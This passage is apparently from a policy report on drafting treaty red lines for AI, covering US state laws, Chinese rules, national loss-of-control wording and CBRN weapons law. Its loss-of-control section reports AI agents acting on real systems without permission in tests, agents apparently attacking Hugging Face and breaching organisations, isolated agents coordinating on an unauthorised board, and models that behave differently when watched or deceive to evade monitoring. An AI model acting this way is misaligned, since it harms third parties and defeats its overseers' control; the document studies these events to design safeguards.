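California's SB 1047, the first of the two bans, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would also have needed a way to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

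New York's legislature passed a similar rule the following year in the RAISE Act. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least one billion dollars in damage. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a CBRN weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

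The 2025 text was strict in other respects. It defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation, so the ban could have applied to a company that used a dangerous model only in-house. The state attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court to order the developer to stop. The developer was responsible for harm caused by another person only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm. An agreement covering CBRN weapons will need a rule of this kind, since the person who builds the weapon will rarely work for the developer.

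New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's newer and milder law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the 2025 article in full, and its new section on developers' duties covers transparency and contains no ban on deployment. According to BillTrack50, fines fell to 1 million and 3 million dollars, and the law now takes effect on 1 January 2027.

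AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) gives 19 December 2025 as the date of enactment, and the original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026. The amendment became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex (2026). Based on these dates, New York had a binding ban on deploying dangerous frontier models for eight days. That was too short for a court to interpret "unreasonable risk", so a drafter who borrows the phrase will have no case law to rely on.

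New York's law no longer contains the ban, but it now describes the danger better. The 2025 definition of critical harm did not mention loss of control by name. The 2026 text lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of three ways a catastrophe could happen. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement covers models that EU rules may not, although developers only have to report on them.

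### The California model

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, the bill it replaced, as a stricter version. SB 53 is now the model for state law on severe AI risk, so its definition of "catastrophic risk" is the most useful part for a drafter.

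Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
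- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition covers CBRN uplift and loss of control directly, but infrastructure only in part. It would cover a model that attacked a power grid on its own, if the damage was large enough. If a utility put a model in charge of the grid and the model blacked out a city by mistake, the definition would probably not apply, because the blackout would be neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes, and the model would still have been under its user's control.

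Three exceptions narrow the definition further. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Separately, the act's duties do not apply where they strictly conflict with a developer's federal contract. These exceptions suggest what an American negotiator might ask for in a treaty, especially for government work.

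Instead of attaching a ban to this definition, the law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and take both into account when deciding whether to deploy a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), analysing an earlier version of the bill, observed that it prescribed no particular standards for these plans. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some threshold, releasing it breaks the law and can cost the company up to 1 million dollars per violation. If the company makes no such promise, releasing the model does not violate its framework.

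A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. On a literal reading, it could raise its threshold, release the model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. The attorney general could object to a false or misleading statement, but the law does not require the new threshold to be as strict as the old one.

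The reporting rules are firmer. Developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and those in New York will have 72 hours. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For loss of control, a model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring can count as an incident before anyone is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

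Reports can still miss the warning signs that matter most for prevention. Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared SB 53 with the AI Act and, according to Schwab and colleagues' summary, found no duty to report near misses, no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The EU's two-day reporting deadline for infrastructure covers irreversible disruption, but only once it has happened.

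Illinois adopted the third law of this kind, SB 315, in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds an annual audit in which an independent third party must check a developer's compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits begin in 2028, and repeated violations carry fines of up to 3 million dollars, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can expose a company that ignores its own safety plan, but it will not help much if the plan itself tolerates too much risk.

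### Washington and the state laws

Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported when Illinois's governor signed SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three states' laws "essentially a national framework", created without federal action. That fairly describes what large companies must now do, but it exaggerates how secure the laws are. Congress can override them, and California's SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

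The Trump administration wants a single federal AI law instead of separate state ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's act is in tension with that aim. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

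At least one federal bill would go further than the state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The ban depends on participation, so a developer would not breach it merely because its model produced alarming test results.

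For a treaty, the gap between state and federal law matters more than the details of either, because only the federal government can negotiate and ratify treaties. The state laws show that American companies can operate under a shared definition of catastrophic risk, but they are weak evidence of what a president would sign or the Senate would approve.

### China

China's binding rules on generative AI mainly regulate content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. They prohibit, among other things, content that incites subversion of the state, endangers national security or promotes terrorism. Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably break these rules, but the measures do not mention CBRN weapons, loss of control or AI in charge of infrastructure. Like the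 AI Act, they do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

The Chinese system includes a review before public launch that the Western laws lack. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, and in practice it waits for clearance before launching. The state can therefore hold back a release without relying on the company's judgment. The review focuses on content and was not designed to test whether a model could resist being shut down.

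China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is also binding and now has an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not prohibit developers from doing anything in the three domains.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, comes closest to the subject of a treaty. It discusses AI escaping human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends measures against both. It is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. A drafter can cite it as evidence that Chinese officials recognise these dangers, but it does not indicate which prohibition they would accept.

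### Whether a conditional duty is a prohibition

None of these rules meets the Global Call's strict definition of a red line, because none forbids a capability or use in the three domains under all circumstances. But some can stop a release, and a drafter has to decide whether to cite those as precedents for a ban.

| Rule | Legal force | What can stop a release | Who sets the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
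| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | An order from the Commission | The Commission, case by case |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer's finding that a risk is unacceptable | The developer |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The statute, as courts read it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Replaced in March 2026 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | The statute, as courts read it |
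| SB 53 and RAISE Act, 2026 text | Binding; New York from 2027 | A promise in the developer's own framework | The developer |
| China's generative AI measures | Binding | Refusal of clearance, mainly over content | The authorities |

The argument for calling these rules prohibitions is that they can have the same effect as a ban. A developer that obeys "do not release if the risk is unacceptable" must withhold a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper called the safeguard and deployment duties in New York's 2025 text "fundamentally different" from transparency requirements, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A rule can also be a prohibition even if its standard is open. The law forbids dangerous driving without listing every dangerous speed, and drivers have to judge for themselves, though a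 court may later disagree.

However, the comparison with driving works only if someone else can overrule the driver. Under the Code of Practice, the developer sets the tiers, runs or commissions most of the tests, estimates how well its safeguards work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Two companies with equally dangerous models could set different tiers, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking its commitment. Even an inspector who knew everything about the models would need to read each company's framework to identify a breach.

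The Code limits this freedom. Signatories must justify their criteria, and independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The Commission can reject a poor justification and, since August 2026, follow up with an order. But the AI Office needs enough experts to challenge a frontier developer on technical grounds. When the Code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and said the office seemed to lack the capacity to follow frontier developments.

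New York's 2025 text is therefore the best precedent for a conditional ban, although it is no longer law. The developer made the first judgment under a standard that was the same for every company, but a court could substitute its own judgment and halt the deployment. Measure 4.2 of the Code is a voluntary promise backed by a regulator. SB 53 requires companies to keep their promises but does not require them to promise any particular limit.

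Schwab and colleagues list the EU among the six jurisdictions with a prohibition in the severe domains. Article 5 contains no such prohibition, so the entry may well come from the Code. If so, a drafter who does not accept the developer's own judgment as a prohibition would have to remove the EU, leaving five.

"Unreasonable risk" worked in New York's statute because a single court system would eventually have settled its meaning for every developer the act covered. If a treaty copied the phrase, each government would interpret it for its own companies unless the parties agreed on a common level of risk or gave an international body the final decision. A government worried about falling behind would have an incentive to find its own developers' risks reasonable.

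## Drafting a prohibition on loss of control

Governments have written more about loss of control than about the other severe dangers, but a drafter cannot simply merge their texts into a clause. Schwab and colleagues compared four formulations, from the United Arab Emirates, the Australian state of New South Wales, India and the EU. They found that no two share a threshold or a trigger (the event that makes a rule apply). The four also bind different people and forbid different things.

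### Four national formulations

The Emirati wording is the strictest and the hardest to apply. Under a guideline in the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), AI systems "should not be able to autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans". The sentence has no exceptions, but the guidelines are non-binding and cover only systems that make or inform "significant decisions", meaning those that could seriously affect a person or society. The document's definitions do not include "autonomously", "hurt" or "deceive". Any chatbot that can write a convincing falsehood is arguably able to deceive, so a treaty that copied the sentence would immediately put most of the AI industry in breach. It is also unclear who has to comply, because this guideline mentions only the systems, while many of the others give tasks to developers or operators.

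The guideline just before it is closer to the usual meaning of loss of control. It calls for people to be able to control AI systems throughout their operational lifetime, and for designated individuals to be able to override systems that significantly affect people's lives. However, the duty of control applies only "to the extent permitted by technology". A treaty most needs to cover the case where nobody knows how to control a very capable system, but under this wording the system's developer complies by doing nothing.

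ITU's *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates* shows that Dubai's AI principles repeat word for word the sentence about hurting, destroying or deceiving humans. The large Emirati share of the inventory's loss-of-control provisions may therefore partly reflect one idea counted more than once. According to Schwab and colleagues, the binding data protection rules of Dubai's financial free zone also set a condition on retaining control of a system, and accredited outside bodies can certify that a system meets it. The certification framework covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. It is a small precedent, but few texts in the inventory are binding and also provide for outside checks.

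New South Wales has divided the risk of losing control into points that officials can check. Its AI Assessment Framework of 2026 includes limits on self-replication and a switch for stopping a system in real time. Agencies also consider whether they can shut a system down without it resisting, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions on testing whether people can stop or override a system, three in New South Wales and one in India. The state's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) adds that agencies should set an agent's authority in advance and prevent the agent from changing it.

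Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* says the framework is mandatory across the state government, but the framework puts no duty on the company that trained the model. An assessment now takes less than 30 minutes instead of days, according to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. That is enough time to fill in a form about shutdown resistance but not to test for it, so most agencies will probably have to rely on what the supplier tells them.

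India takes a procedural approach. Its 2025 guidelines, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, require human approval for critical actions that an AI system would otherwise take autonomously. The rule is meant to correct a situation described in the introduction to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), where systems already plan and act "with minimal human supervision". An approval requirement leaves a record that an inspector can ask for, but the drafter would still have to define a critical action and deal with staff who approve everything. A document on India's AI principles from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, sets a looser standard, under which humans should keep meaningful control "wherever possible". A company could use that wording to argue that human review is impossible at the speed its product works.

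Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to proceed with a model only if they find the risk acceptable, so each company's own assessment determines whether it must stop. The Code does not prohibit any behaviour by an AI system.

### Nineteen unauthorised actions

A recent series of incidents shows how much these four rules differ. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models companies voluntarily submit. Its incident report dated 4 August 2026 describes AI agents that acted without permission against real systems and people during its tests. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Schwab and colleagues count nineteen such events in ten test runs. None of the four rules covered a British institute, but a drafter can ask how each would have applied to these events if it had.

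| Formulation | Breached? | By whom? | Who would know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati guideline | If an agent hurt or deceived a person and its work informed a significant decision | Not stated | An outside auditor, if the decisions were critical |
| New South Wales framework | If an agent copied itself past a limit or the tester had no way to stop it | The agency running the agent | The agency, and an expert reviewer in some cases |
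| India's guidelines | If the action was critical, since nobody had approved it | Whoever ran the agent | Whoever kept the approval records |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the developer found the risk unacceptable and went ahead anyway | The developer | The developer, and the AI Office through the developer's report |

The most awkward answers are in the third column. Under the Australian and Indian wording, AISI would be the offender because it ran the agents, while the company that built the model would have done nothing wrong. A treaty with this effect would discourage the testing it depends on. The obvious remedy is to exempt tests, as California's law already does for deception that a test was designed to provoke. But the exemption should cover only what happens inside the test environment, because AISI's agents acted on real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. A tester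 who knows that an agent has got out should have to stop the run and warn whoever is affected.

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of similar events in their own tests. In these cases the same company had built the model and run the test, so it is easier to say who was responsible, but it was harder to find out what had happened. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

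If a treaty had relied on developers to notice a breach, detection would have been slow in both cases. In OpenAI's case the victim noticed before the developer did, which suggests that a treaty should let anyone report a suspected breach, including companies and people outside AI.

### Proposals from outside government

Scientists and campaigners have written more precise wording than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, three of which concern loss of control:

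- No AI system should have the ability to make copies of itself or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross another red line.

The Beijing line on copying and improvement also covers the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability. By adding "assistance", it requires a person to take part, which goes further than the Global Call's example on self-replication. That example requires only human authorisation, so a company could authorise a model once to make as many copies as it needed. The Beijing line on power is too vague for a treaty. An agent that rents a second server to finish a task has increased its power, and reasonable inspectors would disagree about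 whether it had done so "unduly".

The red line on deception protects the others, since a system that can reliably mislead inspectors can hide any other breach. The statement also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross a line. Developers can already supply tests, but nobody can yet prove mathematically how a large language model will behave, so a treaty that required such proof would in practice ban these models.

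Participants in the Athens Roundtable's London session discussed more technical measures. Some wanted an outright ban on models that update their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while in use. Others wanted to deny advanced models direct access to the computers they run on and to large financial or cloud computing services, so that a model could not acquire resources for itself. Participants also discussed a ban on hidden, coded communication between AI systems. The Future Society reports that none of these ideas had full consensus.

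The ban on updating weights is the easiest to verify, because an engineer with access can check whether a model's weights change after release. It would have to cover only advanced general-purpose models, since some ordinary recommendation systems also learn while in use. Denying models access to cloud services would be much more expensive, because companies already sell agents that manage cloud servers for their customers. Participants also doubted that it would work, since a capable model might find a way around the restriction or persuade a person to obtain what it needed.

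The OpenAI incident shows that a ban on coded messages could be too narrow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Agents can coordinate in plain language if no one is reading their messages. A better clause would forbid operators to run agents with communication channels that the operators have not approved and do not monitor, whether or not the messages are in code.

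The most far-reaching proposal would restrict building AI systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and believe that developers are not on track to make such systems safe. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

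The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold above which California's law calls a model "frontier". By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted amount and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Companies could keep using current models but could not train replacements with as much compute.

Since better methods could make models more capable without more computing power, the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Inspectors would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and at first have physical access to the places where they run. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. To monitor research, inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

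Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. It would give up useful AI, end America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information during inspections. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they consider these smaller than the ones on the present course. They admit that the political will does not exist and offer a version in stages. They argue that governments should accept these drawbacks if there is even a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller, or expects safety research to catch up in time, has little reason to accept them.

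### Behaviour, capability or development

Each of these texts forbids either a system's behavior, its capabilities, or its development. That choice matters more than the exact wording because it determines what an inspector has to look for.

A ban on behaviour is the easiest to justify to the public and the least costly to industry. It doesn't affect a capable model unless the model deceives its operator, copies itself or acts without permission. The AISI events would breach a clause that forbade unauthorised action on other people's systems. But such a ban applies only after the system has acted, and by then people may be unable to regain control. A treaty also binds states, which cannot promise how a machine will behave, so the clause has to become a duty on the people who build or run the system.

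A ban on capability can take effect earlier. A tester can put a model in a sealed environment and see whether it manages to copy itself. But the skills a model needs to copy itself also make it useful. An agent that can rent a server, install software and move files for an engineer already has most of what it needs, provided it can get hold of its own weights. What it can do also depends on its tools and permissions, which its operator can change after the test. The clause would have to specify the test conditions, for example that a model must fail to copy itself even with the widest access its developer plans to sell.

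A ban on development depends least on whether tests of the system give truthful results. Inspectors can observe chips, buildings and electricity use whatever the test results, and it is clear which company or state is responsible for a training run. However, the size of a training run is only a proxy for danger. A limit on size would catch large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones, and the error would grow as methods improved. The limit also would not have made AISI's nineteen events a breach if the models had been trained before it took effect.

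A treaty that governments might sign soon would do better to start with a duty on people, triggered by an AI system's behaviour. The clause could say that if an AI system has acted on outside systems without authorisation, anyone operating it must stop it, report the event and keep it stopped until an independent body agrees that the cause is fixed. The breach would then be a person's decision to continue, which is much easier to prove than a machine's intention. AISI would not have breached this clause when its agents got out, but it would have if it had knowingly kept them running. The developer would need a matching duty not to supply the model to others until the fault was repaired.

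This clause covers warnings and would be useless against a system that nobody can stop. A drafter who takes that possibility seriously also needs a limit on development. The limit could apply only to AI systems that improve themselves or build their successors without human approval, which would make it much narrower than a general cap on training. Governments that reject a general cap could still agree to this limit, because most would presumably want a person in charge of such work.

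### Self-improvement that has already begun

Participants in London objected to a limit on self-improvement because developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so there is no natural point at which self-improvement starts. Any line would be contentious, both technically and politically. It would force a company just above it to stop while leaving one just below it room to grow.

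An arbitrary line can still be useful. A driver's ability doesn't change suddenly at the legal alcohol limit, but the limit works because police can measure a driver's alcohol level and everyone knows the limit in advance. The difficulty with setting a limit on AI self-improvement is that nobody has an equivalent measure. The Future Society's account recommends automatic restrictions once AI abilities reach certain milestones, but the thresholds are "yet to be defined".

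The Beijing statement avoids the problem because its test is whether a person approved and took part, however much of the work the AI system did. An inspector could check this by asking who authorised a training run and what that person knew. This test becomes weaker as AI systems do more of the research, because the person approving a change may no longer understand it. A drafter could require the approver to record the reasons for each decision and forbid a developer to start a run that its staff cannot explain. These requirements would slow research, which is part of their purpose, but would also give companies a strong reason to ask for exemptions. The London participants expected governments and companies to invoke national security and claim that superficial oversight was enough.

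### Systems that behave differently under test

The London participants also noted that some advanced models already behave differently when they know someone is watching. A model could hide a dangerous ability from a tester or follow the rules only until its release. The worst case for the treaty is also the most dangerous system, one that passes every test because it is good at deception. The Beijing red line on deception has the same problem, since a tester would have to establish that a system cannot mislead testers.

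The objection is a reason not to rely on a passed test, but a failed test is still evidence. If an agent acts without permission in a test, as AISI's did, that behaviour occurred regardless of what the agent would have done elsewhere. A treaty can therefore treat a failed test as proof of a problem without treating a passed test as proof of safety. The burden of proof in the Beijing statement fits this approach, because a developer would have to offer more than passed tests.

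Participants also proposed mandatory monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. This could reveal a plan that the model conceals in its final answer, but only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Limits on chips and training avoid this problem because they do not depend on how a model behaves. This is the best argument for some limit on development, even for a drafter who finds the superintelligence draft excessive.

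### No older treaty to extend

The Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions already forbid the weapons that an AI system might help someone build. Several participants in London wanted to base the CBRN red lines on existing conventions because new binding treaties are so hard to negotiate. A prohibition on loss of control can't be based on an existing treaty, because none forbids letting a machine escape human control.

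Without an older treaty to copy the prohibition from, the drafter has to define everything, including the systems covered and the meaning of control. Procedures can still be borrowed. The superintelligence draft takes its methods from arms control, including export controls and challenge inspections, which one party can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention has provided for such inspections since the 1990s. Inspectors would need different training to look for data centres instead of chemical plants, but the procedure would be familiar to negotiators.

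A country's refusal to join is also a bigger obstacle than the lack of a treaty. The London participants considered coordination between the United States and China a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the two enforced the pause worldwide. These are rough guesses about a halt to development. A duty to stop and report a runaway agent would put a country at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals refused to join, so a smaller coalition could adopt it first.

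## Drafting a prohibition on AI help with CBRN weapons

There is already more law on CBRN weapons than a drafter can use in one clause. Almost every state has joined the treaties against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council has ordered all UN members to keep such weapons from terrorists. This existing law is probably why the mapping of twenty jurisdictions found only one prohibition specific to AI.

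But governments wrote these rules to target states with weapons programmes and people who want weapons. Nearly every rule therefore depends on what someone intended or knew, which is hard to prove against the developer of a general-purpose model. A new clause is worth negotiating mainly to cover such developers.

### The older law

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It has 189 parties, according to UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has 193, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members.

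| Provision | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| BWC Article I | States | Never develop, produce or keep biological weapons |
| BWC Article III | States | Transfer them to nobody, and help no state to get them |
| BWC Article IV | States | Prohibit and prevent them at home |
| CWC Article I | States | Never develop or use chemical weapons, or help anyone to do so |
| CWC Article VII | States | Make the same acts a crime for people and companies |
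| NPT Article I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Transfer nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no other state to get them |
| NPT Article II | All other parties | Do not make nuclear weapons or seek help in making them |
| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Give non-state actors no support, and outlaw their weapons work |
| US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act (1998) | People and companies | Do not knowingly make chemical weapons or help others to |
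| UK Biological Weapons Act 1974 | People and companies | Do not make biological weapons or supply agents for them |

Article I of the BWC covers biological agents, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their type and quantity have no peaceful justification. It does not list specific agents. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and the CWC applies the same idea to chemicals. A pathogen designed by an AI system is therefore already illegal if its maker has no peaceful reason to have it.

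Two 2025 papers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, disagree about whether this definition still works. *Redefining Biological Weapons* argues that new technology is outpacing it and proposes expanding it to include harm to infrastructure and "cyber-biothreats". *The INTENT Framework* considers the definition sound and says the weakness is that malicious intent is hard to prove, which has left the treaty without a way to verify compliance. The second paper has the better diagnosis for AI help. The definition clearly covers a pathogen made for murder, but its general purpose criterion depends on purpose, and the developer of an AI model that helped make the pathogen meant to sell a useful product.

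The treaties also differ on who must not receive help. Article III of the BWC, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, bars a party from transferring biological weapons or agents to any recipient, but its duty not to assist covers only help to "any State, group of States or international organizations". A government that gave a terrorist only advice would not breach that duty. A drafter who copies only one assistance clause should use Article I of the CWC, which forbids assisting "anyone", "in any way".

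Resolution 1540 covers much of what the BWC leaves out. It requires every UN member, including states outside the treaties, to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors who make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against anyone who assists them. It also requires controls on "related materials", which include technology on a country's own control list if someone could use it to design such weapons. A government could therefore bring a dangerous model's weights under the resolution by adding them to its list, without negotiating with anyone.

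Neither the three treaties nor resolution 1540 covers radiological weapons, such as a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty on them in 1979, but governments never concluded one. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 requires its parties to punish individuals who use radioactive material to kill, but it does not forbid states from having radiological weapons. A clause that banned AI help with "weapons prohibited by existing treaties" would therefore probably not cover them.

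### A state that uses a model in a weapons programme

A government laboratory might use an AI model to design a pathogen for its army. If the state belongs to the BWC, it breaches Article I once the work counts as development, whether or not the laboratory used AI. The same is true of a chemical weapon under the CWC.

It is less clear when development begins. The BWC does not mention research, and a design on a computer is not yet a biological agent in any quantity. The government could also claim that it made the design to test a vaccine, which would be a legitimate purpose. AI strengthens this excuse because it lets scientists do more of the work on a computer before anyone has to grow an organism. An AI agreement could state that designing a weapon on a computer is part of developing it.

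Nuclear weapons need separate treatment. Non-nuclear members of the NPT may not manufacture them or seek help in doing so, whether from a foreign scientist or, on a natural reading, a foreign company's AI model. But the United States, Russia, China, France and the UK may lawfully use AI on their own arsenals, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. None of these countries would sign a clause against all AI help with nuclear weapons. The agreement concerns civilian AI, so the drafter can exempt existing state arsenals without weakening it much.

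A ban specific to AI therefore adds little for state programmes. The older law is limited here because violations are hard to detect. The CWC has inspectors, but the BWC has none, and a model running on a government's own computers leaves even less for outsiders to see than a laboratory does.

### An individual who asks a model for help

Making a biological or chemical weapon with a chatbot's advice is a crime in both the United States and the UK, and it can carry a life sentence.

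If a person has only asked a model questions, whether they have committed a crime depends on the country. An attempt under American federal law requires a substantial step towards the crime, and in England the act must be more than merely preparatory. A few questions would rarely meet either test. A prosecutor could not rely on conspiracy either, because it requires at least two people and a model is not a person. British terrorism law goes further. It can punish someone for collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without proof of a plan, unless the person has a reasonable excuse.

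If a chemist knowingly advises someone on making a chemical weapon, prosecutors can charge them both. If a model gives the same advice, they can charge only the person who received it. That person is still guilty of whatever he did, so a treaty would add little by covering him. It would be more useful for the treaty to impose a duty on whoever supplied the model.

### A developer that releases a capable model without meaning to help

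The American statute forbids "knowingly" helping anyone, in any way, to make a chemical weapon. A separate federal law on teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction comes even closer to what a model does, but it too applies only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that a particular recipient plans to use it for one. A developer whose tests show that its model could help a poisoner still doesn't know of any particular person who plans to use it that way.

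American courts are unlikely to close this gap by themselves. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their services and failing to remove it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the chemical weapons statute to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car, letterbox and door handle, although her conduct fit the statute's literal wording. Since the court read the statute this narrowly even for someone who intended harm, judges would probably not extend it to a company with no such intent.

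The British act has wording that a drafter could use. Since 2001, it has forbidden a person to transfer a biological agent or toxin if the person "knows or has reason to know" that it is likely to be kept or used for non-peaceful purposes. A supplier that ignores obvious warning signs can therefore be guilty without having wanted to harm anyone. But the rule covers only the agent or toxin itself, so a company whose model supplies only instructions probably does not break it.

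The developer's home state may still have a duty. Article IV of the BWC requires it to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons under its jurisdiction, and a government arguably fails to do so if it lets a company release a model known to help with them. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release or stopping their deployment. No court or treaty body has ruled that this breaches Article IV, and a ruling would be hard to get before anyone had developed a weapon. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If judges applied the same reasoning to biological weapons, releasing the model would not put the state in breach until someone used it to develop one.

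### How much current models help

A drafter needs some evidence that AI models help with CBRN weapons to justify a new duty on their developers. At a meeting whose findings the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published, some participants emphasised that general-purpose models give more people access to biological knowledge, while others worried more about specialised design tools, which may increase what experts can do. Experiments have mostly tested the first concern.

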